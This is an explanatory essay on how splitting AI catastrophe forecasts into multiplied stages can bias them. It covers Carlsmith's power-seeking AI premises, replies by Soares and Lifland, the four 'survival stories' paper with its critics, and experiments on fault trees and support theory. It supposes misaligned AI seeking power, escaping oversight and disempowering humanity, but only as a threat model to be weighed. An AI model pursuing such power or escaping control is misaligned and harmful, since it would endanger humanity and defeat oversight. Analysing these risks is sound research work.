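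The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%. Someone splits it into two dozen parts, and a cautious reader assigns 95% to each, which multiplies out to 29%. To get back to 90%, the reader would have to assign each part 99.6%, which sounds far too confident. Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about overconfidence were especially likely to make this mistake, because they had learned that events people call 90% likely happen less often than that. Their low estimates for each stage make them overconfident that the whole event won't happen.

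A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster moves every probability one-fifth of the way towards 50%:

stated probability = 0.5 + 0.8 × (true probability − 0.5)

She then reports a true 95% as 86%. Six stages, each with a true probability of 95%, have a 74% chance of all happening, but her product is 0.86⁶, or 40%. With ten stages, the figures are 60% and 22%. If she estimated the probability that all six happen directly, she would make the adjustment only once and report 69%.

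People might do this without being timid. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) derived the same kind of formula from imperfect memory. They assumed that people judge a probability by counting remembered occasions, and have a small chance *d* of misreading each one. If the true proportion is *P*, the average estimate is *P* + *d* − 2*dP*. With *d* at 10%, someone with 100 memories, 95 of which include the event, will count 95 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 86 on average. But they apply their model only to simple probabilities, not to conditional ones like those in a chain, and no one has memories of AI catastrophes to count. Laboratory experiments on how people respond to different structures are more direct evidence.

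Critics of long chains tend to forget that the model also raises probabilities below 50%. Lifland's six credences for Carlsmith's premises were all at least 75%, so reversing the adjustment would raise his corrected product from 35% to about 55%. Carlsmith's own credences include two of 40%, which would fall to 37.5%. That nearly cancels the increases elsewhere, so his answer would rise only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Both calculations leave the last premise at 95%, because the model never produces a stated probability above 90%. Silver's six 50% figures wouldn't change.

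So this kind of reluctance would explain very little of a gap between Carlsmith's 5% and another estimate of 15%. It could explain more if people avoided high probabilities but gave low ones freely. That would be a different bias from the preference for middling numbers that Yudkowsky described, and it would need separate evidence.

### Routes that skip a stage

Like Carlsmith's six premises, a chain can leave out routes to the outcome that skip a stage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write down exactly what is missing. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. Let E be a permanent loss, meaning human extinction, a collapse that civilisation can't recover from, or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. If Q is the probability of avoiding E given C, then

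P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The first term is a two-stage chain. The second covers permanent losses that happen without such a catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take them back. An analyst who leaves out the second term assumes it is zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate these quantities. For example, if C has a probability of 10% and Q is 70%, the chain gives 3%. If there is also a 2% chance of permanent loss without C, the total is 5%. The missing term can't be negative, so leaving it out can only make the estimate too low, whereas mistakes in the stage probabilities can make it too high or too low.

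The number of missing routes is a poor guide to their total probability. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the chain covers only the one in which all five are true. But as *Multiple stages of fallacy* argues, the outcome often implies most of the premises, so the other combinations add little probability. Power-seeking AI can't disempower humanity if nobody can build it, or if it never does anything very harmful. Carlsmith's second and third premises are less essential (someone might, for example, deploy a dangerous system when a safe one was just as easy to make), but he added only a percentage point or two for all such cases.

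Silver's last stage turned out to be optional. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates during the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the party convention. If Silver had put a 40% chance on a contested convention and a 50% chance on Trump winning one, the last stage would have had a probability of 60% + 40% × 50% = 80%. The whole estimate would then have been 2.5% instead of 1.6%. Yudkowsky himself thought this defect had not mattered much in Silver's case.

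Kaufman responded to the same objection by asking what the other routes were. He considered physically repairing the frozen body instead of scanning and simulating the brain, but the chemicals that protect the body from ice damage are toxic, and he put the chance of success below 0.1%. A forecaster can also set aside some probability for routes that nobody has thought of. But a critic who says that an estimate is several times too low because of missing routes still has to explain why those routes deserve that much probability.

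### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith had read both Yudkowsky and Kaufman, and his report lists three biases that could affect an argument with many premises:

1. It may be hard to imagine properly updating on the earlier premises, so forecasters treat the premises as less correlated than they are.
2. The answer may depend too much on the number of premises, since people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.
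3. The conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

Carlsmith accepted that the third bias applied to his own estimate. His shorter, three-premise version of the argument was a first attempt to address the second bias and possibly the first. But he also warned that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can make it easy to miss how many separate things have to happen. A bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and some events do depend on many conditions.

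The model of reluctance provides a check on this warning. If an event requires six stages, each with a true probability of 52%, the whole event has a probability of 2%. A forecaster who moves every figure one-fifth of the way towards 50% will put each stage at 51.6% and get a product of 1.9%, which is nearly right. If she estimates the event directly, her answer will be about 12%. For six stages at 95%, the direct estimate was much better, at 69% against a true 74%, while the product was 40%. In this model, multiplying stages gives a poor estimate when each stage is nearly certain, as does estimating directly when the whole event is improbable.

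The same calculation raises a doubt about using fewer premises as a remedy. The last credence in Carlsmith's three-premise version is 20%, for a claim that roughly combines the last three premises of the longer version. If reluctance had pulled his credences towards 50%, that 20% would be too high, and reversing the adjustment throughout the short version would lower its estimate from 4.6% to 2.7%. The short version would then need a larger correction than the long one, and it would need to be lowered, whereas Yudkowsky's argument suggests raising it.

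### Whether the method is a fallacy

A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule, which is a theorem, is false. The commenter thought the real errors were treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly, and that too many people remember the fallacy's name but not these errors. Readers of Yudkowsky's original post had similarly complained that the name let critics dismiss a list of stages without showing that any number on it was wrong.

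Some practical experience supports the method. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used it all the time. Kaufman pointed to conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate what share of potential customers will get through every step to a purchase. He said multiplying estimates for each step works much better there than guessing the overall rate. But a business can often get its conditional probabilities from data, by measuring how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to imagine theirs, which Kaufman agreed was hard.

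Nobody in this dispute produced a track record showing that multiplied estimates are usually too low. Yudkowsky offered two examples, and only Silver's had an outcome to compare with the forecast. *Multiple stages of fallacy* agrees with Yudkowsky about the direction of the bias, with 75% confidence in its claims overall. But its author had seen people assert an empirical tendency several times without seeing good evidence for it.

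A more recent argument about AI shows how the accusation works in practice. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He multiplied five probabilities:

- 90% that people build artificial superintelligent agents
- 30% that ordinary training fails to align them with human interests
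- 30% that more sophisticated methods fail as well
- 40% that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss
- 80% that the AI is able to defeat humanity

He expected the objection and wrote that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages. He added that "Errors are possible in both directions", since people also forget to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the estimate had all three defects on Yudkowsky's list.

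The objection about middling probabilities is the weakest of the three. Three of the five figures are below 50%, and reversing the one-fifth adjustment would lower the answer to 2.1%. The objection about missing routes is stronger, although one of Harms's examples is deliberate misuse of AI, which Bentham's Bulldog had estimated separately at 8% and never meant the 2.6% to include. Gradual disempowerment, or one rogue system among many well-behaved ones, would be a better example of a missing route.

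Updating matters most for the second and third figures. If ordinary training has failed to align these systems, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so the more sophisticated methods are also more likely to fail. Increasing that one figure from 30% to 50% raises the answer from 2.6% to 4.3%. Harms doubts that the original numbers already allowed for this, because Bentham's Bulldog defended them partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it from general uncertainty rather than from the details. To show where this can lead, Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given survival so far, because 99% sounds reasonable for a distant year. Multiplying these chances gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance of doom.

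In that example, multiplying the stage probabilities makes catastrophe look more likely, because survival requires every stage to succeed. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes a similar point about arguments that list many possible routes to an event.

An estimate of catastrophe risk that multiplies the probabilities of successive stages can also be too high. Ignoring positive correlation between the stages makes the product too low, but related errors in the stage estimates can push it either way, as Lifland and titotal agreed. Overestimating each of six stages by just 10% makes the product about 1.8 times its correct value, and underestimating each by 10% cuts it roughly in half.

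### When the accusation holds

To show that an estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy, a critic has to find a probability that is too low or a route that the estimate leaves out. If the complaint is about updating, the critic can ask the forecaster to suppose that the earlier stages have happened and explain how they came about before she gives the next probability. If her answer goes up, her original figure was not properly conditional. If the complaint is that she was reluctant to give high probabilities, the critic needs evidence that a particular stage is more likely than she said. If the complaint is about missing routes, the critic has to describe some and estimate how likely they are. The corrections must also outweigh any mistakes that made the estimate too high.

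Suppose the forecaster with 5% and 15% wants to explain the whole gap by saying that Carlsmith's six-premise estimate understates the risk. She could keep his 80% for incentives and 95% for the final premise, and reach 15% by raising both of his 65% figures to about 86% and both of his 40% figures to about 53%. Or she could leave all six figures unchanged and find other routes to the same outcome with a total probability of 10%, twice that of the original chain. She might have good reasons for either change, but they would have to come from her beliefs about AI, because the number of premises is the same whether the right answer is 5% or 15%.

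## Catastrophe as the narrow target, or survival

Carlsmith's six premises make catastrophe a narrow target, because all six must hold for it to happen. Someone who thinks survival is the narrow target can instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. A forecaster who gives every item a middling probability will conclude from the first list that humanity is probably safe, and from the second that it is probably doomed.

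There is no logical reason to prefer listing the conditions for catastrophe over listing the conditions for survival. If a catastrophe happens exactly when A, B, C and D all happen, then survival happens exactly when at least one of them doesn't, so an AND gate for one outcome is an OR gate for its opposite. Reliability engineers use both fault trees and success trees, which end in the system working. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* covers them in one chapter because comments on one "can be read across" to the other. Engineers do have a practical reason to start from failure, because people often find it easier to agree on what counts as a failure, according to a course on dependable systems at the Hasso Plattner Institute (2013).

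An event and its absence can also both be written as AND lists, in which every item must hold. An AI takeover by 2070 might require that people build a dangerous system, that it escapes their control, that nobody stops it and that the result is permanent. Avoiding a takeover requires getting through the years to 2040 without one, and then through the 2040s, 2050s and 2060s.

### One risk, two lists

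Suppose the true risk is 50% and each list has four stages. If the stages on a list are equally likely, each has a probability of about 84% given the earlier ones, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.50. A forecaster who moves every probability one-fifth of the way towards 50%, the habit modelled earlier, reports each stage as 77.2%. With the catastrophe list, she gets a risk of 0.772⁴, or 36%. With the survival list, she gets a 36% chance of survival, which implies a 64% risk.

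Positive wording alone would not change her answer. If she gave the chance that each of the four catastrophe stages *doesn't* happen, she would report 22.8% for each. Survival needs only one of the stages not to happen, so her chance of survival would be 64% and her risk would again be 36%. She gets the other answer only if she starts from a list of things that survival requires.

The truth isn't always halfway between the two results.

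| True risk | Estimate from four stages of catastrophe | Estimate from four stages of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 37% |
| 50% | 36% | 64% |
| 95% | 63% | 95% |

If the true risk is 5%, each catastrophe stage has a probability of about 47%, which the habit hardly changes. Each survival stage has a probability of nearly 99%, which she reports as 89%, and the error compounds across the four stages. In this model, she does better by breaking down whichever outcome is less likely, but she needs a rough estimate of the risk to know which one that is.

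### Soares's objection to Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that Carlsmith had chosen the wrong outcome to break down. Carlsmith added replies throughout the text.

Soares started with the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. Its premises are that APS systems become feasible to build by 2070, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and that unsafe ones then disempower people on the scale of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's credences were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because some catastrophes would not fit all three premises. He mostly hoped that AI would take longer than he expected, and he told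 Carlsmith that the odds would be much better if it arrived after 2070.

The two answers differ by a factor of 17, whereas the two lists in the 50% example differed by a factor of 1.8. Soares and Carlsmith were answering the same three questions, so they clearly disagreed about AI, as Soares himself said. On a log scale, more than half of the gap comes from the third premise. Soares expected few AI systems to be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this view, and had been considering whether to change the fifth of his six premises to reflect a stronger link between these two capabilities.

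They also disagreed about how people would respond to a smaller disaster. Soares pointed out that a pandemic costing about $10 trillion had not led the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that it might, but thought a disaster of that size was unlikely, again because few systems would be able to do that much harm but no more.

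Soares separately criticised the method, arguing that people who try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* required steps will drift towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those figures, and Soares worried that the format had largely produced it. The closeness is only weak evidence of drift, since plenty of well-founded estimates would also fall between 1.6% and 12.5%. Carlsmith's answer also didn't rise when he cut the argument to three premises, as it should have if drift were responsible. But this is only weak evidence against drift, because he had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions.

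Soares's own numbers are a better test. He guessed that he would get less than 77% from the six-premise version, then filled it in off the cuff with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of 69%. He was certain of the incentives, so the premise about how hard safe systems are to build was effectively the same in both versions, yet he gave it 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. His last three figures multiply to 90%, but he had given 95% to the single premise that roughly covers them. He got a lower risk from more premises, as he had predicted. However, the gap is small, he was rounding to the nearest five points, and he knew which direction would support his theory.

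### Positive wording and required conditions

In the short positive version in his appendix, Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible. If they do, there is a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is still an 80% chance that no catastrophic disempowerment follows. Any one of these is enough to avoid this kind of catastrophe, so the total is

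35% + 65% × 65% + 65% × 35% × 80% = 95%

Soares replied that this still breaks down catastrophe into required steps. Someone giving middling answers to the positive questions would drift towards a survival chance of 7/8 with three premises and 63/64 with six, as before. Carlsmith explained that he had mainly meant the positive wording to address a different habit, in which people give low probabilities to whatever claims they read because they think scepticism is virtuous. Such a reader would give a low risk in one wording and a low chance of survival in the other. He also suggested expanding the argument into many more premises to bring out requirements hidden in the existing ones, but did not attempt it.

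Soares wanted forecasters to compare a list of things catastrophe requires with a list of things survival requires. As an example of the second, he wrote that for humanity to reach 2070 alive, it needs all three of:

- at least 20 years to prepare
- an alignment problem (the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend) that is pretty easy
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it

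Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but thought the result would depend mainly on whether survival needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. For example, if survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, the total chance of survival is 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%. The three original numbers are unchanged, but the estimated risk falls from 77.5% to about 54%.

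Carlsmith thought it takes judgement to tell how many things an event really requires. His example of an event with many requirements was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying probabilities is clearly appropriate in that case. When a hidden factor links several stages, he recommended making it a premise. For example, Silver could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner, and then added the chance that Trump would win without being one. For AI, Carlsmith suggested factors such as a sudden jump in capabilities, a generally incompetent response from civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general.

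Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but maintained that survival was the outcome with many requirements. He later wrote a much longer list of these requirements. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the organisation that first builds the technology has to tell real solutions from fake ones. He recognised that multiplying the probabilities of meeting each requirement could be the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. The requirements are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others.

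A calculation with made-up figures shows how much the correlation can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be competent about AI, in which case it has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten requirements. Otherwise it has a 50% chance of meeting each. The overall chance of meeting any one requirement is 54.5%, and multiplying that by itself for all ten gives 0.2%. The correct chance of meeting all ten is about 6%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Soares made a similar point about his own list. However many problems he added, he said, his probability of survival could not fall below his probability of being wrong about humanity's competence. He remained pessimistic because he thought that probability was low.

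### Reaching a safe state

Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a similar complaint by comparing AI to a strategy board game. Good players think about which positions would put them well on the way to winning and how to reach one, whereas Carlsmith's premises focus on whether a particular disaster happens. Lifland thought that people should also estimate how likely the world is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and compare the two estimates.

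He gave two reasons to expect a low estimate from the disaster framing. First, a reader may picture one AI system or a small group of them and forget how many companies and governments could deploy one. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Asking about a safe state makes this harder to overlook, since a state isn't safe if the next developer can still cause a disaster. Second, as Soares also argued, when safety is that hard to reach, some premises deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

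The 40% figure assumes that each developer's success or failure is independent of the others'. If all ten use the same methods, and those methods either work for everyone or fail for everyone, the risk is still 5%. A forecaster thinking about safe states can overlook this shared dependence just as easily as someone picturing a single system can forget the other nine.

Carlsmith objected that Lifland's question was too broad. The chance of reaching a good future also depends on whether people misuse well-behaved AI, on risks unrelated to AI, and on whether the future turns out mediocre without an obvious disaster. A forecaster who counts all of these as failures will get a higher figure partly because she is estimating something else. Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have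 emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope. The narrower question, about a stable state without AI takeover, avoids most of the problem.

### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument that AI will become extremely powerful and, if it does, will destroy humanity. They then list four ways in which people might survive:

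- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity because its goals prevent it from doing so.
- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues see a difficulty with each. AI may help to improve AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban has to hold worldwide, even though every country gains by breaking it. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to keep working for the few thousand years their estimate covers. Even small risks add up over that period. A constant 0.1% risk per year, for example, would leave a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years.

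The estimated risk is the probability that the technical plateau fails, multiplied by the probability that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and then by the corresponding probabilities for alignment and oversight, each conditional on all the earlier failures. The paper's sample estimates show how much the result depends on these inputs. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a story succeeds if all the stories before it have failed.

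| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. To keep the risk at 5% or less, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also think there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work in the remaining cases.

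Two slips in the paper show how easy it is to make mistakes with multiplied probabilities. For a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the paper puts the risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴); 24% is the result for five failures. It also states that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that factor applies to their probabilities of destruction. Their probabilities of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of less than three.

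Although this method starts from survival, it still makes catastrophe the narrow target, because humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is the 1 in 2⁴ that Soares would predict for someone giving middling answers. The one-fifth habit also lowers the result. A forecaster who believes that each story has a 90% chance of failing will report 82% for each, and her estimate of the risk will be 45% instead of 66%.

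The method changes how overlooked possibilities are counted. Carlsmith's list counts a forgotten route to catastrophe as survival, while a list of survival stories counts a forgotten route to survival as destruction. The method also changes who has to explain their view. Critics of Carlsmith can object that his scenario is speculative, whereas Cappelen and colleagues ask sceptics to say which survival story they believe and why.

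### When the survival list is incomplete

In a published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that the four stories omit the possibility that many powerful AI systems exist, most with goals that conflict with human ones, but none can take over because the others would stop it. In this case, AI has not hit a plateau, and people's safety does not depend on alignment or human oversight. An estimate that ignores this possibility is too high.

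Adding a fifth story that covers every other way to survive would make the list complete by definition. Dung thought this would not help, since a forecaster can't estimate the probability of a category if she has no idea what is in it. Stretching the oversight story to include rival AI systems has the same problem, unless she had those systems in mind when she chose her number. Dung is right that a label adds no knowledge, but leaving out the fifth category is the same as giving it a probability of zero, and a rough guess may well be better than that.

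Dung therefore treats the estimate from survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and the estimate from an argument like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and he recommends using both. A forecaster who gets 5% from a list of catastrophe premises and 22% from a list of survival stories can consistently believe that the risk lies between them. She has contradicted herself only if her lower bound is above her upper bound, as it would be if the catastrophe premises gave 35%. In that case, Dung says, at least one estimate is flawed.

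The bounds have to apply to the same outcome, and these two sources define it differently. Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but Cappelen and colleagues exclude futures in which AI holds political control and leaves people free to run their own lives. Carlsmith's lower bound could therefore be above their upper bound even if neither source is mistaken. The difference in time frame is not a problem, because a takeover by 2070 is also a takeover within the next few thousand years.

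In their *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle that their method gives an upper bound, and were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubted that the overestimate was very large. They compared their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but the list covers most of the likely ones.

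If the missing story has a 20% chance of working when the other four have failed, it reduces any estimate by a fifth, so the moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes 5% and the pessimist's 66% becomes 52%. It would need a 50% chance to halve an estimate. A story that likely would be hard to overlook in the party comparison, because people have been to many parties and know why guests stay away. But nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, so there is less reason to trust that the list covers the main ways of surviving it.

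Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher who replied, raised an objection in the opposite direction. The method assumes that one successful story is enough for survival. She pointed out that some risks accumulate. In a financial crisis, for example, banks gradually run down their reserves, and then a shock brings down the whole connected system. Widespread use of AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in this way even if the technology had stopped improving. A technical plateau would then not guarantee survival, and an estimate that counts it as safe would understate the risk.

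Cappelen and colleagues answered that they would not call this a technical plateau, because their definition already counts AI as powerful enough if it can cause human extinction over hundreds of years. This definition keeps the argument valid but makes a plateau less likely. A forecaster who gave the plateau story 50% because she expected progress to stop should lower that figure once she learns that the story might also require today's technology to be harmless, even when it is widespread. Dung's upper bound is valid only if she has made that correction.

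### Too many routes to disaster

Forecasters can also exaggerate a risk by listing many routes to it. The Effective Altruism Forum post on disjunctive arguments describes how this works when the routes are mutually exclusive, meaning no two can happen together. Their probabilities add up, so a small overestimate of each one becomes a large overestimate of the total. If ten routes each have a true probability of 1%, the total risk is 10%, but someone who gives each route 3% because that sounds cautious will get 30%.

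The one-fifth habit would distort the estimate far more here, because it turns 1% into nearly 11%. Ten such routes add up to 108%. A forecaster who added them up would notice the error, but according to the post, people rarely do. They are more likely to say that the case for an event "is disjunctive" and leave the impression that the event must be likely.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes an argument of this form. It says the claim that AI capable of science and engineering can quickly outperform humans "has a disjunctive character", because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If each advantage really is enough and has a substantial chance of being real, the claim is likely. To judge how likely, a reader needs probabilities and needs to know whether the advantages would fail together. If they all depend on one assumption,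 the chance that at least one is real can't be higher than the chance that the assumption is true.

The Forum post doesn't show that anyone has made this mistake about AI, and it notes that its criticism applies only where the separate probabilities are too high. Accusing a forecaster of the reverse fallacy therefore requires the same kind of support as accusing her of the original fallacy. A critic has to identify a route that is less likely than she said, or show that she counted overlapping routes twice.

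### What would justify one framing

People often defend a framing by appealing to the default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody acts. For example, it makes sense to ask whether a crew will carry out six repairs if the aircraft will crash unless all six are done, and whether six separate safeguards will all fail if the aircraft will otherwise land safely.

For AI, "nobody acts" could mean that nobody builds powerful systems, in which case they can't cause a catastrophe, or that companies keep building them and nobody works on alignment. The outlook is worse in the second case, but companies still have commercial and legal reasons to avoid selling products that harm their customers. Carlsmith counted market pressure and regulation among his reasons for doubting that a major failure would happen, while Soares expected such forces to be too weak. So they disagreed about the default outcome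 as well as the chance of changing it.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc criticises Cappelen and colleagues for seeming to assume a "default path" to destruction that alignment methods have to prevent, and he asks what would put humanity on that path. He notes that countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Someone arguing that they will would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear war, and explain why leaders might start one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are of roughly comparable strength, and that people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

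Even if destruction is the default, survival may not require many things to go right at once. Cappelen and colleagues treat destruction as what happens when all four survival stories fail, so any one of them is enough to prevent it. In Soares's example, however, survival requires all three of time, an easy problem and competent researchers. A forecaster choosing between these accounts has to decide whether the safeguards can replace one another or each is useless without the rest. For example, a worldwide ban might make alignment unnecessary, but good alignment research might achieve nothing if the company that builds the system ignores it.

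She can test each item by supposing that it fails and everything else on the list goes as planned. For example, she can estimate the chance of survival if there are fewer than 20 years to prepare, but the problem is easy and the researchers are competent. If her estimate is 40%, 20 years of preparation is helpful but not required, and she needs to add the futures in which people survive without it. The same test works on each of Carlsmith's premises. Once she has added the missing futures to both lists, the two estimates should agree.

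## Experiments on how structure changes judgement

Two complete lists can still give different answers, because the way a question is split up affects the probabilities people assign to its parts. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, they describe the same event to two groups, split it up differently for each, and compare the average answers.

### Branches that nobody misses

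*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree. College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divided the delays among the causes on a diagram. Some students saw the full diagram, which had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Others saw a pruned version with only three of the six. The researchers told both groups that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

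Students given a diagram with some causes removed should have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". They moved only a little of it, and so did a group of professional mechanics.

| Who answered, and what was missing | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the pruned diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
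| Students; no battery, fuel system or engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, 39 percentage points should have moved to "other", but only about 6 did. The rest went to the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved their estimates 41% as far as they should have, compared with 16% for the students. The comparison is rough, though, since there were only 29 mechanics in total.

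In a second experiment, which matters more for risk estimates, people who saw a pruned diagram also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. The shorter list therefore lowered the total probability they estimated as well as changing how they divided it. The original paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), also reports that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important, while adding detail within a branch had little effect.

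A forecaster who sets aside some probability for routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of will therefore probably set aside too little. Forecasters will probably also assign too little probability to a catch-all survival story, like the one Cappelen and colleagues' critics discussed.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed, as a general explanation, that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but the second brings more of them to mind. Unpacking means replacing a broad event with a list of the specific ways it could happen.

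The theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*, gives each description a level of support, *s*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If A has support of 3 and B has 9, the judged probability of A is 25%. Unpacking A can raise its support but never lowers it:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

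where A₁ and A₂ are the parts of A. If listing the parts raises A's support from 3 to 5, its probability rises to 36%. If the list is of B's parts instead, and B's support rises from 9 to 15, the probability of A falls to 17%.

Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford undergraduates to judge the probabilities of different causes of death in the United States. On average, the students gave a 58% probability that someone had died of natural causes. When they judged the parts separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, but accidents alone also got 32%, and homicide and other unnatural causes brought the sum to 53%. Psychologists call such judgements subadditive, meaning that the parts add up to more than the whole. More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so adding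 up the parts made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

When there are only two possibilities and neither is broken down, the theory implies that the probabilities people give them add up to 100%. Asking directly about survival should then imply the same risk as asking directly about catastrophe. This mostly holds in experiments. In one exception, researchers asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how likely the opposite was, and the two average answers added up to less than 100%.

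When there are more than two possibilities, a person who judges one of them has to lump the others together. As Brenner and Koehler explain in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, this reduces the support for the others and inflates her estimate of the one she is judging. If different people each judge a different possibility, every estimate is inflated. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found a large effect of this kind among doctors in 1995. Each doctor read about a hospital patient and estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than another ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

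### When listing examples lowers the estimate

Describing an event in more detail sometimes makes it seem less likely, which should never happen under support theory. In one experiment, students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause".

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, tested this by varying how typical the examples were. Typical examples made no difference to the estimate, and atypical ones lowered it. One explanation is that people think about the listed examples instead of the ones they would have thought of themselves. Someone who reads "asthma, the flu" would then give too little thought to the heart disease and cancer covered by "some other natural cause".

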